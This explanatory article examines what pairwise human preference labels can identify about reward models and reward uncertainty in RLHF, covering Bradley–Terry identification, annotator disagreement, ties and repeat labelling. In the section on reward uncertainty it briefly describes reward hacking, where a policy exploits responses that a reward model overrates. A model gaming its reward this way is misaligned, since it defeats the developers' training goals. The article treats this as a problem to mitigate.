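# What pairwise human preference data can and cannot identify about reward uncertainty

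## How comparison labels become reward scores, and what it means to identify something

A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Companies that build language models collect these comparisons from people called annotators and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any prompt and response a numerical score. They then train the language model further to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

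Many reward models now report an uncertainty alongside the score, often as a variance. Larger models and more labels can improve this estimate, but only up to a point, because quite different distributions of reward can lead people to make exactly the same choices, and a dataset of choices cannot distinguish those distributions. Psychologists and econometricians were working on this problem long before language models were trained on human preferences.

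### From two responses to a trained language model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

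*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example label from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison therefore consists of a prompt, two answers and one bit. It doesn't record whether the annotator found the losing answer useless or merely out of date, or whether the same person would make the same choice tomorrow.

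The standard reward model is a language model with a small linear head on top that produces one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Training minimises the average over all labels of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. The language model, which the field calls the policy at this stage, then maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

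$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Developers want an uncertainty as well as a score mainly because of reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates and produces more and more of them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy as pessimism, which means lowering the reward wherever the reward model is unsure. A standard reward model doesn't indicate where it is unsure, so researchers train several and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty, or put a probability distribution over the last layer. If the reward of a response is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the paper derives a pessimistic score of $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.4, a response with a mean reward of 2 enters training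 at 1.2. The variance therefore directly affects what the language model learns to do, even if that variance is meaningless. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report uncertainty, also describes using the uncertainty for active learning, here choosing which pairs to label next.

RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in early 2023. Lambert now describes it as one of several methods, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference labels cover what no program can check, above all style and tone. The large developers still use them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Anthropic also mentions workers who help through "preference selection" in the September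 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither summary gives the amount of preference data used.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's October report on two open models, describes a specialist "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. Its reward model is generative, which means it is a language model that reasons in text before it judges. Nvidia had already trained a generative reward model for an earlier model, partly on human votes from the Arena website, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the choice by citing several studies in which such models generalised better than the standard kind. A label that records only a winner contains the same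 one bit whichever kind of reward model is trained on it, though a generative one may well turn those labels into scores that generalise better.

### Choice as noisy utility

The loss function above comes from a theory of how people choose. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two stimuli has an internal response to each, that these responses vary from occasion to occasion, and that the person picks the stimulus with the larger response at the time. The economist Daniel McFadden gave the theory its modern econometric form in 1974. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers used such models for perceptual discrimination and for choices between modes of urban transport before anyone used them for text.

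The general version is the random utility model. Response $i$ has utility $U_i=r_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is a fixed reward and $\varepsilon_i$ is random, and the person prefers response 1 when $U_1>U_2$. The random part can stand for a passing mood or a careless reading, or for differences between the people who happen to be labelling. The probability of preferring response 1 depends on the reward gap $\Delta=r_1-r_2$ and on the distribution of the errors:

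$$P(1\succ 2)=P(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1<\Delta).$$

Everything now turns on the errors. Suppose that they are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with distribution function $F(e)=\exp(-e^{-e})$ and density $f(e)=e^{-e}\exp(-e^{-e})$. Fix $\varepsilon_1=e$. Response 1 wins if $\varepsilon_2<e+\Delta$, which has probability $F(e+\Delta)$. Averaging over $e$ gives

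$$P(1\succ 2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-e}\exp\!\big(-e^{-e}(1+e^{-\Delta})\big)\,de .$$

The substitution $t=e^{-e}$ turns this into an easy integral:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The reward-model loss is its negative log-likelihood. Training a standard reward model therefore means fitting a random utility model with Gumbel noise by maximum likelihood, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes.

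Thurstone's own errors were Gaussian. If $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, their difference is Gaussian with variance $2s^2$, and

$$P(1\succ 2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the probit model.

Suppose response 1 has a reward of 2 and response 2 has a reward of 1, so the gap is 1. Under Bradley–Terry, response 1 wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73.1%. Under probit with $s=1$, it wins with probability $\Phi(0.707)$, about 76.0%. Reward learning works in the other direction, inferring the gap from the percentage. If 73.1% of annotators prefer response 1, the gap is 1 under Bradley–Terry and 0.87 under this probit model, and we cannot tell from that percentage alone which gap is correct.

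### Identification and the shortage of data

Econometricians have a vocabulary for this situation. Write $\theta$ for everything that a model leaves open, and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of observed data that a given $\theta$ implies. Two values $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are observationally equivalent if $P_\theta=P_{\theta'}$. The same term applies to two models that imply the same data, as Bradley–Terry and probit do for a single pair of responses. A quantity $g(\theta)$ is identified if all observationally equivalent values of $\theta$ agree on it. And if the data have distribution $P$, the identified set of the quantity contains every value still compatible with $P$:

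$$\{\,g(\theta): P_\theta=P\,\}.$$

The quantity is identified when the set has one member. If the set still contains every value that was possible without the data, the data are useless for that quantity, though they may be useful for others.

In the example of the 73.1% share, if an analyst assumes Bradley–Terry, the identified set for the reward gap contains only the value 1. (The standard Gumbel distribution also sets the unit of reward by convention, because the labels don't determine one.) A more cautious analyst might assume only that the link function, which turns a reward gap into a choice probability, increases with the gap and equals one half at zero. The identified set then contains every positive number, so this analyst knows which response has the higher reward but not how much higher. The two analysts have the same data and reach different conclusions only because their assumptions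 differ, so a claim that comparisons identify some feature of reward means little without the assumptions behind it.

A shortage of data and a failure of identification both leave a quantity uncertain, but more labels can fix only the shortage. Under Bradley–Terry, 100 independent labels on this pair would give the reward gap with a standard error of about 0.23, and 10,000 labels would reduce the error to about 0.023. The sum of the two rewards, however, is not identified, because rewards of 2 and 1 imply the same 73.1% share as rewards of 102 and 101. Unlimited labels would determine the gap exactly but give no information about the sum.

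### A free constant for every prompt

The sum stays unknown because choice probabilities depend only on differences. Lambert states the point for a single constant: add the same number to every reward and no probability changes. With language models the freedom is much greater. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, never a response to one prompt with a response to another, so the constant can be different for each prompt. For any function $c(x)$ whatsoever, the rewards

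$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

are observationally equivalent to $r(x,y)$. The table shows two reward functions for a pair of prompts.

| Prompt | Response | Reward function A | Reward function B | Chance of winning its pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History question | Better | 2 | 2 | 73% |
| History question | Worse | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| Draft an email | Better | 7 | −3 | 73% |
| Draft an email | Worse | 6 | −4 | 27% |

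A scores both emails above both history answers, and B scores both emails below them. No number of comparisons within prompts could favour A or B. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model behind the early RLHF recipe, was trained on 33,000 prompts by Lambert's count, and its labels leave one such constant undetermined for each prompt.

There are standard ways to pick one reward function out of the equivalent ones. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to sum to zero. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward function becomes unique once the reward of one reference action is known. These are conventions, like measuring altitude from sea level, and they add no information about people. Nvidia recently used a similar approach during training, in which the reward model compares every response from the policy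 with one fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it. This gives each prompt a zero point, but Gemma will answer some prompts well and others badly, so a score of zero can mean different quality on different prompts.

A trained reward model outputs definite numbers that someone could compare across prompts, but their level comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the functional form. Liu and colleagues show this for a linear reward $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $\eta$ their weights. Only the directions of $\eta$ that change reward differences are identifiable. If no combination of the features depends on the prompt alone, the labels identify $\eta$ and therefore the level of every score. That level still depends on the assumption of linearity, because adding a prompt-only term $c(x)$ to the reward would change the level and fit the labels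 equally well. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility and recommends checking reward models by their accuracy on fresh pairs, their calibration and the behaviour they lead to.

The free constant doesn't affect the best policy in the basic RLHF recipe. In the formula for that policy, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The constant starts to matter when we measure uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one trained to A and the other to B. They make the same prediction for every comparison, yet their scores for the better email are 7 and −3, a variance of 25. The worse email has the same variance, so a penalty on variance lowers both emails' scores equally and also cancels. The penalty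 no longer cancels once the members also differ in the gaps between scores. If member $k$ gives one response the score $c_k$ and the other $c_k+g_k$, the two variances differ by $\mathrm{Var}(g)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,g)$, and the covariance depends on constants that the labels don't determine.

### The most that comparisons can encode

So far the argument has started from rewards and asked what labels they produce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, go the other way. They begin with the distribution $P$ of triplets (prompt, chosen response, rejected response), without assuming that any reward exists, and ask what it contains. Their answer is the conditional preference distribution. Take two responses $i$ and $j$ to one prompt, and let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that a triplet drawn from $P$ has that prompt, with $i$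 as the chosen response and $j$ as the rejected one. The distribution then assigns to the pair the number

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{q_{ij}}{q_{ij}+q_{ji}}.$$

This is the share of labels on that prompt and pair that favour $i$. Otherwise, $P$ contains only how often each pair comes up for comparison, which reflects how the developer collected the data. So a set of such triplets can provide information about preferences only through these shares.

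A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the shares only if each response $i$ to the prompt can be assigned a positive number $h_i$ such that the odds of $i$ over $j$ equal $h_i/h_j$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws given the prompt, for instance when one generator supplies good responses and a separate one supplies bad responses. Conversely, any shares that fit Bradley–Terry could have come from independent draws of this kind. They warn that the condition may fail when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, which is a natural way to make preference data.

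Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C each 73.1% of the time. No Bradley–Terry model fits these shares, because 73.1% corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2, which implies 88% for A over C. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds a projection, which is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true shares, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears. If all three pairs appear equally often, the projection gives about 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C. All three numbers are wrong, even with infinite data. If nobody ever compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts 88% for the missing one. The fitted rewards thus depend partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect.

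Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result on synthetic data with 16 items. They perturbed shares that follow Bradley–Terry so that no reward function could reproduce them, without changing the projection. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 labels, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original shares, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the perturbed ones. The second error was still shrinking slowly at the largest sample, so the experiment alone does not show how low it would go, but the theorem guarantees that it cannot fall to zero.

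Their work also covers the shortage of data. The number of labels needed depends on the margins, meaning the reward gaps between responses, and on connectivity, meaning how well the comparisons in the data link the responses on which the reward model will later be tested. To see whether this matters outside synthetic data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested them on comparisons from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, had larger margins than the one trained on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, but it was less accurate (74% against 78%) and had less than a quarter of the connectivity. At zero connectivity, the shortage becomes a failure of identification. If the responses to a prompt fall into two groups that no comparison links, a flexible reward model can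 shift one group's rewards relative to the other's by any amount and fit the data equally well. Comparisons never link responses to different prompts, which is where the free constants come from.

The conditional preference distribution also limits what can be learned about reward uncertainty. Two accounts of how rewards vary are observationally equivalent if they imply the same preference shares, at least in data that do not record who gave which label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when many people's labels are pooled, the fit gives a single score that depends on how the data combine them. Three responses to one prompt form three pairs, so even infinite data yield only three shares. A Gaussian distribution over the three rewards has nine parameters (three means, three variances and three covariances), which three shares cannot determine on their own.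 Adding responses does not help, because $m$ responses give $m(m-1)/2$ shares, while the Gaussian has that many covariances plus $m$ means and $m$ variances. The shares therefore cannot determine all the parameters unless further assumptions tie them together.

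## What disagreement about a single comparison can mean

Anonymous comparison labels give one number for each pair of responses, the share of annotators who chose the first over the second. A 50% share could mean that every annotator finds the choice hard and would answer differently on another day. It could also mean that half of them like long answers and half like short ones, and each would give the same answer every time. Or nobody may have a preference, and people click at random because the form requires a choice.

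A developer would want to treat these cases differently. If annotators are wavering, it makes sense to average their labels. If they stably disagree, no single response will suit everyone, and the developer might personalise the language model. If nobody has a preference, either response will do, or the question was a bad one. The random utility model represents all three cases with one random term. More labels of the same kind can reduce the learner's own ignorance, but they don't help to separate these cases.

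### One vote and the populations behind it

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate the three cases without assuming that any reward exists. In their model each annotator has a stable type $z$, which covers lasting tastes, values and ways of reading the instructions. An annotator of type $z$ prefers response 1 with probability $p_+(z)$, prefers response 2 with probability $p_-(z)$, and has no strict preference with probability $a(z)$. Write $m(z)=p_+(z)-p_-(z)$ for the direction in which this type leans. The three probabilities add up to one, so $|m(z)|\le 1-a(z)$. If $Z$ is the type of a randomly chosen annotator, three quantities describe the population:

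$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m(Z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}(m(Z)),\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[a(Z)].$$

The average direction $\mu$ runs from −1, when everyone always prefers response 2, to 1, when everyone always prefers response 1. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance between annotators in their average preference, so it excludes variation within a single annotator's answers. The non-binary mass $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

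Most forms don't allow it. The model assumes that an annotator with no preference then tosses a fair coin, so type $z$ chooses response 1 with probability $p_+(z)+a(z)/2=(1+m(z))/2$. Averaging over annotators gives

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1+\mu}{2}.$$

The labels therefore identify $\mu$. (It counts votes and ignores how strongly people feel, so it isn't the population's average reward.) For the other two quantities, Saravanan and colleagues prove that the values compatible with a given $\mu$ are exactly those with

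$$\alpha,\tau\ge 0,\qquad |\mu|+\alpha\le 1,\qquad \mu^2+\tau+\alpha\le 1 .$$

The upper limits on $\alpha$ and $\tau$ follow from $|m(z)|\le 1-a(z)$. Averaging this inequality gives $|\mu|\le 1-\alpha$. Because $m(z)$ lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so $\tau+\mu^2=\mathbb{E}[m(Z)^2]\le 1-\alpha$. Every pair $(\alpha,\tau)$ within these limits can occur. A population of identical annotators with $m=\mu$ and $a=\alpha$ has no persistent disagreement, so $\tau=0$. A population reaches the upper limit for $\tau$ if a share $\alpha$ never has a preference, a share $(1-\alpha+\mu)/2$ always prefers response 1, and the rest always prefer response 2. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value of $\tau$ in between without changing $\mu$ or $\alpha$.

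A 73.1% share, for example, means that $\mu=0.462$. The non-binary mass can be anything up to 0.538, so more than half of the annotators might have no preference. Persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.786. Both quantities can be determined only if the vote is unanimous, in which case both are zero.

The ambiguity is greatest for a 50–50 vote. The three populations in the table produce identical forced-choice labels.

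| Population | Persistent disagreement $\tau$ | Non-binary mass $\alpha$ | Same person changes answer when asked again | Picks "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps that never waver | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Suppose the labels came from one of two such populations, and a developer wants to know which. The labels have the same distribution either way, so any test is equally likely to select the first population whichever one supplied them. Its error rates for the two populations therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, even with unlimited labels.

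### Asking the same person twice

One remedy is to show some annotators the same comparison again. Let $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ be the two answers, coded 1 for response 1 and −1 for response 2, and suppose that they are independent once we fix the annotator's type. Each answer then has mean $m(Z)$, so their product has mean $m(Z)^2$. Averaging over annotators gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}]=\mu^2+\tau,$$

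and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves $\tau$. Persistent disagreement is thus the covariance between a person's two answers.

The same result has a simpler form in terms of disagreement rates. Two answers coded 1 and −1 differ with probability one half of one minus the mean of their product. For two different annotators, and for one annotator asked twice, this gives

$$D_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2},\qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},\qquad \tau=2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}).$$

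If two different people disagree on a comparison 50% of the time, and the same person gives a different answer 20% of the time when asked again, persistent disagreement is $2\times(0.50-0.20)=0.60$, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

This number is a variance, so quite different populations can share it. In one possible population, 60% of annotators have fixed views, evenly split between the two responses, and the other 40% choose at random with equal probability. In another, everyone has a strong but imperfect leaning, with half of the people choosing response 1 about 89% of the time and the other half about 11% of the time. Both populations have $\tau=0.60$. Four answers from each person would distinguish them, because the product of four answers has mean $\mathbb{E}[m(Z)^4]$, which is 0.60 in the first population and 0.36 in the second.

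Repeats also don't identify the non-binary mass. The 40% who choose at random might be torn between the two responses or indifferent to them, and their repeated forced choices would look the same either way. With $\mu=0$ and $\tau=0.60$, the non-binary mass could still be anything from 0 to 0.40.

### A button for "no preference"

The other remedy is to let annotators decline to choose. The share who decline is then $\alpha$, and the difference between the two remaining shares is $\mu$. These shares do not determine $\tau$, because someone who picks response 1 today may be committed to it or may pick response 2 tomorrow. A developer who wants all three quantities needs both remedies. Saravanan and colleagues add that asking people twice, with the option to decline each time, also reveals whether the same people keep declining and whether they lean towards one response when they do choose.

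People often choose a tie button when they have one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. In more recent votes of this kind, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports 18.7% ties and another 17.0% for "both are bad". These answers differ, because a voter might find both responses unacceptable and still think one of them worse. If a form merges the two into one button, its data identify only their total.

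Tang and colleagues found little support for treating a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, as rating systems usually do. Draws were about as common between models with very different ratings as between closely matched ones, but 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 had rated very easy. Leaving draws out of the rating updates improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%. The two *responses* in a draw may still be equally good, since a weak model and a strong one can both answer an easy question perfectly.

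Developers often discard tied pairs before training. Whether this is harmless depends on where ties come from. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare two classic extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. In the one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, an annotator declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold $c$, so that for a reward gap $\Delta$

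$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma(\Delta-c),\qquad P(2\succ 1)=\sigma(-\Delta-c),$$

and the remaining probability goes to ties. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, and keeps the odds between the wins at $e^{\Delta}$.

Suppose response 1's reward is 1 higher than response 2's, and votes follow Rao and Kupper's model with $c=\ln 3$, which makes two equally good responses tie half of the time. Then 47.5% of annotators choose response 1, 10.9% choose response 2, and the rest declare a tie. If the developer drops the ties, response 1 has 81.3% of the remaining votes, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives a reward gap of 1.47. If votes followed Davidson's model instead, dropping the ties would give the correct gap of 1. The votes on a single comparison can't show which model is right, because each model has two free parameters and the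 votes provide only two independent shares to fit.

Chen and colleagues also tested keeping tied pairs in the training data for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding ties made translations and summaries worse with the ordinary method, but not with versions built on the two tie models. Their ties were pairs with nearly equal automatic scores, though, and human ties may be more varied.

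### When the coin is not fair

Rao and Kupper's model also conflicts with the assumption that people without a preference toss a fair coin. In the example above, a forced choice would return response 1's share to 73.1%. So about 62% of the 41.5% who would have declared a tie choose response 1 when they have to choose, because they noticed a difference that was too small to report.

That bias at least favors the better response. Others may not, for instance if indifferent people choose the longer answer or the one on the left. Suppose indifferent people choose response 1 with probability $(1+b)/2$. Saravanan and colleagues show that the labels then identify only the sum $\mu+b\alpha$. If $b$ is unknown, a 73.1% share is compatible with any $\mu$ between −0.269 and 0.731, so we can no longer tell which response has more support. At the lower end of this range, nobody strictly prefers response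 1, 26.9% strictly prefer response 2, and everyone else is indifferent and chooses response 1.

A developer can check for this by giving the button to a random half of the annotators. Their responses give estimates of $\mu$ and $\alpha$, while those of the other half give an estimate of $\mu+b\alpha$. Subtracting $\mu$ from the latter and dividing by $\alpha$ gives $b$. This works only if the button doesn't alter people's preferences, for example by leading them to skip hard comparisons.

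### How many labels it takes

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results on simulated annotators. They fixed $\mu$ at 0.40, built 143 populations that covered the region of compatible values, and drew 100,000 forced-choice labels from each. The estimates of $\mu$ were practically the same for all 143 populations, as the theorem requires.

They then simulated a developer who has to choose an action for each of 360 comparisons. The right action was to ask a better question if $\alpha$ exceeded 0.15, to personalise if only $\tau$ exceeded 0.15, and otherwise to average out the noise. Each action was right for a third of the comparisons, but the developer could not tell which from the forced-choice shares. Adding repeats let the developer find the comparisons with high $\tau$ but not those with high $\alpha$, and the reverse was true of adding the button. The developer needed both to recover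 all three groups. The simulated annotators follow the model exactly, so this tests the algebra and the estimators but provides no evidence about how real annotators behave.

Even in these ideal conditions, $\tau$ is hard to measure. The largest simulated budget was 64 repeat pairs per comparison, which gives a standard error of about 0.12. The comparisons where averaging was the right choice had a true $\tau$ of 0.02, only 0.13 below the threshold, so by a normal approximation the developer would wrongly personalise about 15% of them.

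The paper also gives a guarantee. Let the margin $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between any true value of $\tau$ or $\alpha$ and its threshold, let $Q$ be the number of comparisons, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability of getting any action wrong. The number of repeat pairs per comparison that suffices is

$$n_R=\frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}.$$

For one comparison with a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, this is $3200\times\ln 120$, or about 15,300 repeat pairs. The guarantee also requires about 61,300 single forced-choice labels and 960 labels from the form with the button. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and they come from a conservative inequality. A normal approximation suggests that about 400 repeat pairs would put the threshold two standard errors away. Even 400 is unrealistic, because preference datasets typically have only one or a few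 annotators per comparison.

Pooling comparisons makes the task manageable if the developer needs only an average. The formula $\tau=2(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}})$ is linear in the disagreement rates, so it also holds for averages over many comparisons. Suppose a developer samples 800 comparisons and has one annotator label each of them twice, then samples another 800 and has two different annotators label each one. The average $\tau$ then has a standard error of at most 0.05.

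The two rates must come from the same kind of comparison, and both labels in a pair must concern the same comparison. If all the repeated answers are pooled, their covariance is too large because it includes the variance of $\mu$ between comparisons. For example, if everyone agreed on the winner of every comparison, and response 1 won half of them, the pooled covariance would be 1. Squaring an estimate of $\mu$ for each comparison also introduces error. With four labels per comparison, it understates $\tau$ by as much as 0.25 on average.

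The average also doesn't show *which* comparisons divide people. To estimate that without repeating each comparison hundreds of times, the developer has to assume that similar comparisons, such as all those involving requests for poems, have similar values of $\tau$. A pooled estimate for each group will then be inaccurate for any comparison whose $\tau$ is far from the group's average.

### How often annotators change their minds

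Few studies have measured how often people repeat their own preference judgments of language model responses, and those studies are small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

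These rates are rough because they come from only ten people, and some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. If all of them were reversals, the same-person disagreement rate would be 0.32. Under the model, different people can't disagree more than half the time, so $\tau$ could be at most 0.36 in a population this inconsistent. The different-person rate can't be calculated from this study, because participants judged answers to their own questions, based on their own personal details.

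Repeats have a weakness of their own, which is that people may remember what they said. Suppose an annotator recalls and repeats the earlier answer with probability $r$, and otherwise answers afresh. The estimate of persistent disagreement then approaches

$$\tau+r\,(1-\mu^2-\tau).$$

When people are asked to make the same comparison twice, memory of their first answer makes noise look like stable disagreement. If each person is equally likely to choose either response, but half of the second answers are repeated from memory, the estimated share of disagreement that is stable is 0.5 when the true share is 0. Waiting longer before asking again reduces this problem, but people's tastes may change over a long enough gap, which makes stable disagreement look like noise.

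Reversing the order of the responses also helps, because someone who always clicks on the left will then appear perfectly inconsistent instead of perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines a long delay with a reversed order, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were instead of choosing the better one. Some developers may already have suitable data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends having annotators label some items twice as a check on their work, and developers could also use those labels to estimate $\tau$.

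Evidence also suggests that forced choices create a lot of apparent disagreement. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of responses and could answer "same". They agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a difference and the other did not. If the groups had flipped a fair coin instead of answering "same", they would have disagreed on at least 17% of the pairs, and the coin flips would have caused at least about three-quarters of that disagreement. Many of the pairs concerned mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where lasting differences of taste are probably less common than in creative writing.

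### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the comparisons. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and excluded pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then took a sample of these disagreements and assigned one or more causes to each by hand.

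| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. That seems plausible, since errors account for a minority of cases and some people surely do like shorter answers. But the annotators did not label the same pair twice, so the data can't rule out that many of them would change their minds. If one answer has 53 words and the other 356, the difference in length may explain why the choice is difficult, but it doesn't show whether someone who chose the short answer would choose it again a few days later. Repeating even a few hundred of these comparisons with the same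 annotators would largely settle the question.

They also found that standard reward models hide the disagreement. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, gave its favoured response an average win probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. One cause is the common practice of training on the majority vote, which treats a 60% share as unanimous and so loses even $\mu$. In their experiments on MultiPref, training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote reduced the average win probability on tied pairs from 66% to 58%.

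A high $\tau$ may reflect different interpretations of the question rather than different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so their difference will count as persistent disagreement when the comparison is repeated. Yet clearer instructions might remove it, and personalising the language model would be the wrong response. To find out whether interpretations differ, the developer has to ask annotators how they understood the question, or give them a more precise one and see whether $\tau$ falls.

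### Preferences that the question creates

The model assumes that annotators have stable leanings before anyone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this holds for many questions. They cite research on "non-attitudes", the answers people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion, and evidence that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

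In PRISM, some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where such repeated scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the percentages describe the kinds of inconsistency, not how common it is. A person who scores a greeting at random might still choose fairly reliably between that greeting and a rude one.

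Wording can also affect ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

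In PluriHarms, the inconsistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than everyone else did, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. But the result is still a reason to doubt that answers without a preference behind them cancel out like tosses of a fair coin.

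*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choice was switched. Fifty participants each compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected.

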